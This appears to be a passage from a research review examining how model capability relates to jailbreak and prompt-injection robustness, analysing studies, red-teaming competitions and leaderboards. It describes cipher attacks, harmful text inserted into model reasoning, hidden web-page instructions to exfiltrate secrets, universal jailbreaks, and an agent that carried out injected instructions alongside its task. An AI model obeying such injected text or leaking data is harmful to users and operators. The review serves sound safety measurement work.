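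They also tested safety-capability parity by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet screen its own inputs and outputs. This lowered the attack success rate from 73.8% by only about 10 percentage points. A filter may need to be as capable as the model it protects, but that wasn't sufficient here.

Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models can read more ciphers, but this doesn't show whether they comply with encoded harmful requests more often. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that encoded requests produced gibberish on some older models and harmful answers on some newer ones. But it also reports that models that reasoned first translated the text into plain English and kept their safeguards.

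### Following an instruction in the wrong place

Early work on prompt injection raised the concern that models better at following instructions would also be easier to hijack. In one task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), models had to repeat or capitalise sentences, including one that contained an instruction. The smallest models couldn't do the task. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, then got worse in many series of models because larger models followed the inserted instruction. The study scored the probability given to the right answer, so part of the decline could come from models becoming more confident in wrong answers they already rated as more likely.

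The trend was not universal even then. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) found that larger models, and models better at following instructions, were not necessarily more robust. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024) tested models on translating text with an instruction inserted in it. In most model families, performance fell or varied irregularly as size increased. This pattern reversed for two GPT-3.5 models, and the Llama 2 chat models also improved with size, or got worse and then recovered. More instruction training may help a model work out which instruction it should follow.

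### Recognising the intent behind a disguise

The same ability that lets a model read a disguised request can also let it see that the request is harmful. If an attack succeeds whenever the target understands the request and doesn't refuse, then

P(success) = P(understand) × (1 − P(refuse | understand))

Greater capability raises the first factor, and it lowers the second if it also helps the model recognize harmful intent. As with the rate of useful answers, the outcome depends on which factor changes more.

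Suppose a weak, a medium and a strong model refuse 20%, 50% and 80%, respectively, of the harmful requests they understand. Suppose also that three attacks differ only in how hard they are to understand.

| Attack | P(understand): weak, medium, strong | ASR: weak, medium, strong | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 80%, 50%, 20% | 1 |
| Moderately hard | 0.05, 0.60, 0.95 | 4%, 30%, 19% | −0.5 |
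| Very hard | 0.00, 0.10, 0.60 | 0%, 5%, 12% | −1 |

The models' willingness to refuse is the same in every row, yet the capabilities correlation ranges from 1 to −1. Once every model on the list can read the hardest code, that attack will produce the same pattern as the easy one, and a benchmark that once seemed to show capability harming safety will show the opposite.

This calculation assumes that a model refuses an encoded request as readily as a plain one, but mismatched generalization predicts that it won't. If the refusal rate for encoded requests stayed at 20% for all three models, success on the moderately hard attack would rise from 4% to 48% to 76%. Whether the curve turns down therefore depends on how well refusal generalizes to unusual forms of input.

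### Harmful text inserted into a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and an attacker may be able to insert text into that working. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models a harmless question and inserted one of HarmBench's harmful requests, with a short jailbreak, into their reasoning. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each family, the smallest model gave harmful answers least often.

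When the attack was in the user's message instead, the order reversed, and the larger R1-Distill models were more robust than the smaller ones. R1-Distill is the only family for which the paper reports this comparison in detail.

Both orders are possible because a model can resist inserted text either by refusing the harmful request or by ignoring the insertion and answering the original question. Yang and colleagues count both responses as robust. When the attack is in the user's message, there is no other question to answer, so only refusal counts.

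A hypothetical small model ignores inserted text half the time, and a large one ignores it 10% of the time. When they don't ignore a harmful request, the small model refuses it 20% of the time and the large one 40%. An attack in the user's message succeeds 80% of the time on the small model and 60% on the large one. With inserted text, the rates are 40% (0.5 × 0.8) and 54% (0.9 × 0.6). The large model is better at refusing in both cases, but the small one is safer against inserted text because it more often ignores that text and answers the original question.

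The results fit this account. The smallest models were the most likely to ignore the insertion. In a related test without harmful content, Yang and colleagues started the models' reasoning with a short passage about an irrelevant problem, and the smallest R1-Distill model then did 1.3 times as well as the largest. The larger models were better at identifying such passages as irrelevant when asked, but they seem more prone to continue a line of reasoning once it has begun. In 28 of the 30 failures that the team read, the 70-billion-parameter model went on in the style of the inserted text.

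Most users can't write into a closed model's reasoning, though Yang and colleagues point out that a web search or another tool could bring harmful text into it.

### Rising, falling or highest in the middle

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found all three patterns. The clearest falling trend comes from attacks that require little of the target model. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested public jailbreak templates and found that vulnerability fell steeply with model size within the Llama and Qwen families. The judges agreed less when success rates were high, so the exact size of the gap between small and large models is uncertain, but the gap remained in the study's checks.

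More demanding attacks tend to succeed more often on more capable models. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) tested an attack that relies on the target's own reasoning, and found success rates about 8 to 12 percentage points higher on the larger models in each family. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), a complex multi-step attack succeeded in 63% of attempts against reasoning models and 31% against other models, while a common type of role-play succeeded in 41.5% and 37.6% respectively. The two groups may also differ in their safety training, which could explain part of the gap. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested attacks on models that rank documents, and found that success mostly rose with model size for Gemma 3 but was irregular for Qwen 3.

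*JailBound* (2026) found the highest success rates on mid-sized models in three families, at 14 billion parameters for Qwen 2.5, 9 billion for Qwen 3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. Competing gains in understanding and recognition would produce this pattern, but so would a single poorly guarded mid-sized model. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found a similar peak for prompt injection on Qwen 2.5, with success rates of 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and 42.5% at 14 billion. That 4.5-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about 6 points even if each rate comes from all 480 of the study's prompts. The larger model also ran in a compressed form, which could have affected its result.

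Newer prompt-injection studies that include closed models find little overall relation between attack success and capability. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents and reports a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and MMLU-Pro scores. Its plot covers 16 models, for which Fisher's approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.68 to 0.25. One of the 16 is a strong Claude model whose runs often stopped early at a spending limit, which makes the link between capability and resistance to attack look stronger than it was.

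Among OpenAI's models, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time on GPT-5 Nano, 26.3% on GPT-5 and 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as part of its job and carried it out along with the user's task. This is consistent with the idea that greater capability makes attacks more likely to succeed until models also get better at recognizing them, but three models with different training are too few to establish this.

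*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The correlation between attack success and GPQA Diamond scores was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. But attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although both models scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond. The most successful strategy was to include fake reasoning text, which resembles the attack that larger models were worst at resisting in Yang and colleagues' study. The competition didn't repeat that test, however, because most of its models had reasoning turned off.

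Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, so they apparently didn't depend on abilities that weaker models lacked. None of the replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. All these models could evidently understand the injected instructions, so the differences between them came mainly from how well they resisted.

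## Comparing models within one family and across developers

Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their competition that model family and training method mattered more for robustness than capability did. If they are right, a correlation between capability and robustness across developers depends heavily on which developers are in the sample. It can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each developer's models.

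### How pooling developers can reverse a trend

Suppose that two developers each have two models, tested with the same attacks and the same judge.

| Model | Capability score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, older | 50 | 20% |
| Developer A, newer | 60 | 10% |
| Developer B, older | 70 | 60% |
| Developer B, newer | 80 | 50% |

Within each developer, the more capable model is harder to jailbreak. But across all four models, the ordinary correlation between capability and attack success is +0.76, so more capable models appear easier to jailbreak. The capabilities correlation, which has the opposite sign, would be −0.6.

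The slopes show where the reversal comes from. Within each developer, attack success falls by 1 percentage point for each extra point of capability. Between the two developers' averages, it rises by 2 points. A line through all four models mixes the two slopes, weighted by how much of the variation in capability lies between developers (80% here) and within them (20%):

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4

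The pooled line therefore mostly compares developer A with developer B. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Pooling can also create a trend that doesn't exist within either company. If attacks succeed 60% of the time on both of A's models and 20% of the time on both of B's, capability makes no difference within either company, but the pooled correlation between capability and attack success is −0.89. A critic could take this as proof that the benchmark tracks capability, when developer B may have done more safety work.

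### What differs between developers

Safety spending is the most obvious confounder, a factor that varies with capability and also affects robustness. A company that can afford a very large training run can usually also afford a large team to attack and repair its models. Training recipes also differ, even between companies that start from the same pretrained model.

Release date matters because newer models are usually more capable, and because their developers have had longer to train against published attacks. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives HarmBench results for the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 24.7% to 3.1%, while that of undisguised harmful requests rose from 22.2% to 33.8%. A general gain in capability doesn't easily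 explain changes in opposite directions, though training against well-known jailbreak templates would explain the fall.

Some companies screen prompts and answers with software outside the model. *JailBound* includes a test of attacks tuned on one open model and used unchanged on others. They succeeded 16.1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 28.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 31.5% to 52.7% on the open models in the main comparison. The two closed models are more capable, but their developers' services may also filter requests, and the study did not separate these explanations.

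### Jailbreaks and model size within a family

Comparing different sizes of one model family removes some of these differences. Mazeika and colleagues did this for HarmBench in 2024, using six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families, but large differences between families, which they attributed to training. Copyright requests were an exception, because the largest models reproduced protected text more often, probably because the smaller ones were unable to reproduce it.

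Results from later studies conflict on whether larger models are more robust. Wu and colleagues tested five of DeepSeek's distilled models on HarmBench and concluded that growth in size may make refusals less stable. When GCG had access to the model's internals, the success rate of its added text rose from 33.44% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.31% at 32 billion. Howe and colleagues found that chat models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family became steadily more robust with size, but *JailBound* found that vulnerability in the same family peaked at 14 billion parameters.

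These three results are more closely related than they look, because all three studies include models built on Qwen 2.5. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training other companies' models on answers from its reasoning model, R1. The 8-billion-parameter model started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other four from Qwen 2.5, although the two smallest used a version specialised in mathematics. The table compares the success rates from Wu and colleagues with those from *JailBound*, leaving out the Llama-based model.

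| Parameters | DeepSeek, direct request | DeepSeek, added text | Qwen 2.5 chat, before search | Qwen 2.5 chat, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | – | – | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 34.4% | 33.4% | 5.8% | 19.8% |
| 3 billion | – | – | 18.2% | 51.2% |
| 7 billion | 40.9% | 43.1% | 18.8% | 57.8% |
| 14 billion | 41.6% | 35.9% | 16.4% | 71.6% |
| 32 billion | 40.0% | 55.3% | 9.5% | 26.4% |

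Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, attack success rises by 19 percentage points on DeepSeek's models in one study and falls by 45 on Alibaba's in the other. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference. Each DeepSeek figure for direct requests matches a whole number of requests out of 320, which gives it a margin of error of about 5 points.

The rise in attack success across the DeepSeek models also depends mostly on the largest one. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the added text worked less often than making the request without it. The search for effective text therefore failed on those two models, so their low success rates are poor evidence that they are robust. Across all five models, the rank correlation between size and attack success is 0.7, and a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

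Howe and colleagues also measured something slightly different, because they attacked only requests that the model had already refused. The figures from Wu and colleagues can be roughly converted to this measure. If *D* is the success rate of direct requests and *A* is that of the attack, the attack must have succeeded on at least (*A* − *D*)/(1 − *D*) of the refused requests. This minimum is 26% for the largest DeepSeek model, but only 4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5% for the Llama-based one. The formula gives no useful minimum for the other two models.

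Success rates for other attacks in the study by Wu and colleagues rose less. PAIR's rate went from 27.8% to 36.7%, and the rate for human-written jailbreaks levelled off at about 41% from 8 billion parameters upwards. One set of results is doubtful, because the study lists the same five figures for TAP, among the attacks with internal access, as it does elsewhere for GCG-T. Wu and colleagues also say that scaling does less harm in OpenAI's models than in DeepSeek's, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of the models tested.

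### Whether models, training or judges explain the conflict

Related models of the same size show opposite trends, most likely because they were trained differently. Alibaba trained its chat models to refuse harmful requests, while DeepSeek's distillation mainly taught its models to reason. The DeepSeek models answered 34% to 42% of harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

Howe and colleagues provide more evidence for this. Besides testing the chat models, they trained classifiers from the Qwen 2.5 models, with no safety training. Attacks on classifiers of different sizes needed a similar number of steps to reach the same success rate. The chat models' steady improvement with size may therefore come from Alibaba's safety training, which perhaps worked better on larger models, rather than from size itself.

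The attacks may also account for some of the conflict. *JailBound* starts from prompts written by a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B and uses that model's chat version to compare its search with older methods, so the attack might suit that model unusually well. Before the search, the 14-billion-parameter model was slightly harder to attack than those with 3 and 7 billion. But the attack's fit to Qwen 14B can't explain the peaks in other families. In Gemma, attack success rose from 24.4% at 1 billion parameters to 65.4% at 12 billion, then fell to 37.4% at 27 billion. In Vicuna, an older family, it rose with every increase in size, from 54.0% to 63.0%.

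One reason to doubt the exact figures in *JailBound* is its comparison of two models built from Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's chat version has refusal training, while the developers of the Dolphin version filter refusals out of their training data. Dolphin should be much easier to attack, but the success rate was 41.6% on Dolphin and 61.2% on Meta's model. Before the search, Dolphin gave unsafe answers to only 16.5% of the prompts. Either many of the prompts did not clearly ask for anything harmful, or the judge's ratings depended on something other than whether the model refused.

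The study runs two searches on each model, one for the most effective attack and one for prompts where a small change flips the model's behaviour. For at least 19 models, the success rates of the two searches differ by exactly 14.4 percentage points. Separate measurements on different models would be very unlikely to produce the same gap that often.

These studies also used different judges. Wu and colleagues used HarmBench's judge, and *JailBound* used a model that estimates how likely an answer is to be unsafe. A second judge agreed about which attack methods worked best on Qwen 2.5 14B, but this doesn't show that either judge was equally accurate on smaller and larger targets. Judge error might contribute to the conflicting results, though it would have to be very large to turn a rise of 19 points into a fall of 45.

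Panfilov and colleagues' fits for Qwen 2.5 don't help, because a strong attacker would succeed so often against every size that differences would be hard to see. To answer the question, someone would have to run the same attacks on both Alibaba's and DeepSeek's versions at each size and score the results with the same judge.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a much larger comparison across developers. The security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a public competition in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their operators' rules. The agents ran on 22 anonymized models from eight developers, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Participants saw each result immediately and could revise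 their attacks. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

The competition combined direct attacks, such as persuading a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records, with indirect prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an event listing. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. Direct attempts to obtain prohibited content, which are closest to ordinary jailbreaks, succeeded 4.8% of the time. Many of the other direct attacks broke a rule specific to one operator, such as a ban on speaking French.

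The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks, taking up to five for each pair of scenario and model, and ran it on 19 models. On average, the attacks succeeded somewhat less often on models with higher GPQA scores, but the correlation was weak. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scores higher on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more robust. Attack success had little or no relation to a model's release date.

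The paper's other example is o3-mini and o4-mini, which have similar capability but very different attack success rates. This comparison is less clean because o4-mini was not in the competition, so no participant had written attacks against it, and because o4-mini also judged the answers in the benchmark. The missing attacks probably matter little, since at most 220 of the 4,700 attacks were written against any one model.

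The number of attacks matters here too. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in close to 100%.

A more informative test compared the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Letting a model reason longer usually raises its scores on difficult tests without changing its developer or release date. If general capability made agents robust, longer reasoning should also make attacks succeed less often. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini. The test is imperfect because it covers only two models and developers train models specifically for their reasoning modes, but it avoids most of the confounding in the plot of 19 models.

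### What an R² of 0.097 means

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares attack data from the same competition with GPQA scores and gives an R² of 0.097, meaning that a linear fit on capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute helped run the competition and refers readers to the joint paper for the methods, so this result is not a separate piece of evidence.

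R² has no sign, but the joint paper describes a negative correlation between capability and attack success. Under the sign convention used for capabilities correlations, the correlation is therefore the square root of 0.097, or about +0.31. If the plot covers the paper's 19 models, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.67, which is consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

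The Institute presents the figure in a discussion of safeguards against jailbreaks. But the competition's attacks included many indirect prompt injections, which were far more successful than the direct attacks. So the figure describes how well agents resist a mixture of attacks, and the correlation for jailbreaks alone could differ.

Once their signs are aligned, the correlations between capability and safety are similar in size: 0.31 (Dziemian and colleagues) and 0.28 (Nguyen and colleagues) for indirect prompt injection, and 0.34 (Wang and colleagues) for jailbreak templates. The intervals are wide, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the more capable models were somewhat safer in all of these samples.

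A weak correlation among leading models can hide a stronger one across a wider range. Suppose that capability and robustness have a correlation *r* in a broad sample. If a second sample has the same slope and the same scatter around the line, but only a fraction *k* of the spread in capability, its correlation will be

*r*′ = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

With *r* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.25, the result is 0.32. Most of the competition's models were among the best of their time, which could be one reason the relationship is much weaker there than in Panfilov and colleagues' wider sample.

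The Institute argues that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies put into them. The plot alone can't show this, because it doesn't measure effort. A comparison within a single model is better evidence. The Institute's experts took much longer to jailbreak it for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, although its general capability was the same in both cases. The Institute also notes that requests with few innocent uses may be easier to block, so effort may not be the only difference between categories.

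This evidence contradicts some people's expectation that smarter models would understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. Davies describes that expectation in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work. Davies sees a slight improvement with capability in the competition data, but says the large gains came from targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

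### Fixed and adaptive attacks in AgentCanary

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark gives an agent working tools on an isolated computer and records the agent's actions. Its 496 basic tasks cover five sources of risk: malicious users, hidden instructions in outside content, corrupted memory, malicious add-ons, and the agent's own mistakes with ambiguous requests. The main measure is the unsafe outcome rate, the share of tasks in which the agent largely failed to prevent the harm.

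Only the tasks with a malicious user resemble jailbreaks. Li and colleagues call them "direct prompt injection", although the user makes the harmful request themselves, sometimes with a false excuse. They ran these tasks both with fixed prompts and with prompts that another model revised in response to the agent's behaviour. The table gives the unsafe outcome rates for Alibaba's models.

| Model | All five sources of risk | Malicious user, fixed prompts | Malicious user, adaptive prompts |
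|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 48.6% | 43.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 43.5% | 41.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 27.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |

In the first column, the larger Qwen3.5 models are safer, and Li and colleagues conclude that size helps but is not enough. The fixed prompts from malicious users show no such trend: of the 46 tasks in this part of the benchmark, the three Qwen3.5 models failed on 18, 20 and 19. The improvement in the overall rate therefore comes from other threats and is not evidence that the larger models are more resistant to jailbreaks.

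Qwen3.6-Plus, which did best of the four on fixed prompts, did worst on adaptive ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did worse on adaptive prompts, rising from 23.9% to 50.0%, as did GPT-5.4, which rose from 21.7% to 39.1%. Anthropic's models did better, perhaps because the revised prompts looked more suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 32.6% to 19.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 28.3% to 19.6%. With 46 tasks, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the smaller changes may be chance, but differences between developers clearly depend on whether the attacker adapts.

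Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the judge, has the best overall score, 14.2 points above the next model. Li and colleagues chose it as judge after a small trial in which it agreed most closely with people. It could still have favoured answers like its own, but it rated GPT-5.4 as safer than itself on the fixed prompts from malicious users, so any bias did not decide every comparison.

### Prompt injection without a judge

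A study of indirect prompt injection shows that trends within model families can conflict even when no judge is involved. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked agents to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to look up a company secret and send it to an outside server. An attack succeeded if the server received the secret. They tried 1,068 versions of the instructions on each of 28 models.

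Across the 15 models with known sizes, there was no clear correlation between size and attack success. In the Qwen3 family, success rose from 8.2% on the 32-billion-parameter model to 28.3% on the 235-billion-parameter one. In Hermes 4, a family from Nous Research, it fell from 6.0% at 70 billion parameters to 0.1% at 405 billion. Every model faced the same test, so differences in training are a likely explanation. But the attack required several steps, and a model that couldn't complete them would look safe.

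Rall and colleagues say that attacks generally had similar success rates against models from the same provider, and they attribute OpenAI's low rates to its training on conflicting instructions. There are large exceptions, such as xAI, where the attacks worked 72.4% of the time on Grok 4 but only 4.5% on Grok 3 Mini. Correcting for developer would not remove this difference, because both models come from the same company.

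### Separating capability from safety training

A better experiment would vary capability and safety training separately. Researchers could give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of safety training. General capability would stay nearly constant, so the copies should score very differently on a good benchmark. Researchers could also give the same safety training to models of several sizes to see how much robustness improves with capability alone.

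Combining the two designs would also show whether safety training works better on capable models. Imaginary results might look like this:

| Attack success rate | Light safety training | Heavy safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 30% |
| Large model | 50% | 10% |

If a developer released only the small model with light training and the large one with heavy training, the public would see attack success fall from 60% to 10%. In the full table, size accounts for 10 points of that fall if training is light and 20 points if it is heavy. Size and training also interact, since heavy training divides the odds of success by 3.5 for the small model (from 1.5 to 0.43) and by 9 for the large one (from 1 to 0.11).

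"The same safety training" could mean the same examples or the same resulting behaviour. If a large model learns more from the same examples, it will refuse more harmful requests even before any attack. Researchers who want to know what a given amount of safety work achieves should leave that difference in the comparison. Those who want to know whether capability helps against the jailbreak itself should compare models that refuse undisguised harmful requests equally often. Either way, they need to check that the models still answer harmless requests.

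The test conditions would have to be equal too. Each model should face attacks adapted to it, with the same budget and system prompt and no outside screening, and the researchers should measure the judge's errors separately for each model. Panfilov and colleagues' contrast between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B resembles the first design, but Meta changed the training for its own reasons, and outsiders can't tell which change mattered. Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained classifiers come close to the second, but classifiers such as spam filters don't refuse requests.

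Researchers who can't train large models can at least compare each model with others from the same developer. They subtract the developer's average capability and average attack success from each model's figures, then fit one line to what remains. In the example of developers A and B, this recovers the slope of −1. Wang and colleagues' within-developer correlation of 0.26 is a result of this general kind. The method removes the effect of anything that is constant for a company, but it can't correct for a company that gives its largest model the most safety training or changes its methods between releases.

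## Measuring the attacker's effort and the loss of safety under attack

A patient expert can push the attack success rate close to 100% on almost any model. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute says it found a universal jailbreak, one method that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it tested. All the systems were equally unsafe by that standard, although some took far more work to break than others. Some testers therefore report the attacker's effort, in hours or dollars. Others measure each model's safety with and without an attack and report the loss.

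### Expert hours

The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak in each that would get help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system, because a publicly known vulnerability still worked. On the second, it took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so a success rate would have shown little difference between the systems.

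Each figure comes from one search, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If two systems are equally hard to break, and an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching, the chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so the chance is 2.3%, or 4.7% counting a gap this large in either direction. The second system also required a new method, which is further evidence that it was harder to break.

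The Institute credits added layers of protection, such as new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Davies reports that a single model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. That 30-fold difference is almost as large as the gap between the two systems. Davies also reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

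The hours needed to break a system depend on what other people have published and on the experts' practice and tools. If someone posted the second system's jailbreak online, the next attacker would need minutes, even though the system had not changed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This test involved a different kind of harm from the 7-hour result, and the team had had more time to learn, so the two times don't show that safeguards had stopped improving.

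Measuring effort alone also leaves out how much the attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that would include both effort and gain. The system would grade a jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software vulnerabilities.

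### The price of a universal jailbreak

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its July 2026 test of four leading models. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, including role-play framings, encodings and follow-up messages, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team tried the attacks on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, it screened each attack on a few requests and ran only the promising attacks on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

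| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost is roughly the price of trying one attack divided by the share of attacks that work. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the share was 1.8%, or about 56 tries. The published costs imply about $4 per try for Grok and $5 for Gemini, ignoring the team's correction for redundant attacks. The dollar figure is therefore still based on a success rate, but it makes differences between low rates easier to see, since a fall from 2% to 1% doubles the cost.

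For the two models with no universal jailbreak, the estimate of the attacker's effort is a statistical lower bound. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, the usual 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 3 in 1,000. A larger test that also found nothing would have raised the lower bound on effort. The bound applies to random search with this toolkit, and expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 (about 12-fold) and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 26-fold).

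The bound also doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left for a later version because they cost much more to run. They excluded, among other methods, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifier in Zhu and colleagues' study. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance to attacks that a person could assemble from publicly available parts.

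FAR.AI's announcement overstates one result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. In the technical report, an attack needs to be universal in only one domain to count, and most of the attacks found by random search were universal in just one. Even among the expert-guided attacks, none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

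The zero for biology may be partly due to the judges missing real successes. Timm and colleagues had three automated judges score each answer, and counted a success only if all three agreed. Compared with human labels, this method wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology the judges missed 33% of real successes, so even a perfect attack would be measured at 67% on average. Timm and colleagues did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread evenly over all attacks. Still, the published counts are probably too low.

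Four models are too few to establish a correlation with capability, but two details of the test are relevant. For almost every chemical and explosives request, every model refused the undisguised version and rated the request as harmful when asked, so the strong and weak models didn't differ in their ability to recognise plainly harmful requests. Timm and colleagues also tested three earlier models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, like their successors, had no universal jailbreaks. Under random search, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than the older Grok 4.3, and at least about as many in every domain except biology. Among these seven models, the developer predicts the result perfectly, and a newer version made little difference.

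### Capable models with weak safeguards

FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, two months earlier. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One jailbreak that worked had been public since the previous DeepSeek model and needed no changes, so finding a jailbreak took almost no effort.

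The model was capable despite its weakness. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write candidate requests in all five domains of their leaderboard and to produce the sample answers behind the scoring guides. Outside experts then reviewed the more technical requests. The team is unlikely to have chosen a model that couldn't write plausible technical text.

F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gives a similar example from a wider comparison of 31 models, in which GLM-5.2 ranks fourth on capability but 24th on F5's security index. F5 sells security products, so it has a reason to stress such gaps, and one model can't establish a trend. Still, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro show that a developer can build a highly capable model without strong safeguards.

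### Safeguards outside the model

FAR.AI tested its leaderboard models through their developers' own services. Those services may screen the prompt, the model's reasoning or the answer, in addition to any refusals by the model. Timm and colleagues say that providers usually do add such layers. An attack then has to get past all of them:

P(success) = P(passes the filters) × P(model complies | passes the filters)

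Suppose a model complies with 40% of the jailbreaks that reach it. If its developer adds filters that let through 5% of jailbreaks, and the model complies equally often with those, the success rate falls to 2%. An attacker who picks attacks at random now needs 50 tries on average instead of 2.5, a 20-fold increase in effort. The model itself has not changed and would score the same on any exam.

The filters can therefore determine the sign of a capabilities correlation. Take five imaginary models, ordered from least to most capable, with attack success rates of 30%, 20%, 40%, 25% and 35%. The capabilities correlation is −0.3. Now suppose that two of the models get filters that stop 90% of successful attacks, and that the models themselves don't change. If the two most capable models get the filters, their rates fall to 2.5% and 3.5%, and the correlation becomes 0.6. If the two least capable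 models get them instead, the correlation becomes −0.6.

A developer is more likely to protect its strongest models, because they could do the most harm. FAR.AI's announcement mentions a company that delayed a launch until it could deploy stronger biological and cyber safeguards. The Institute says that robustness depends partly on which systems companies choose to give their most advanced protection. Such choices would make robustness rise with capability even if capability itself did not make a model more resistant.

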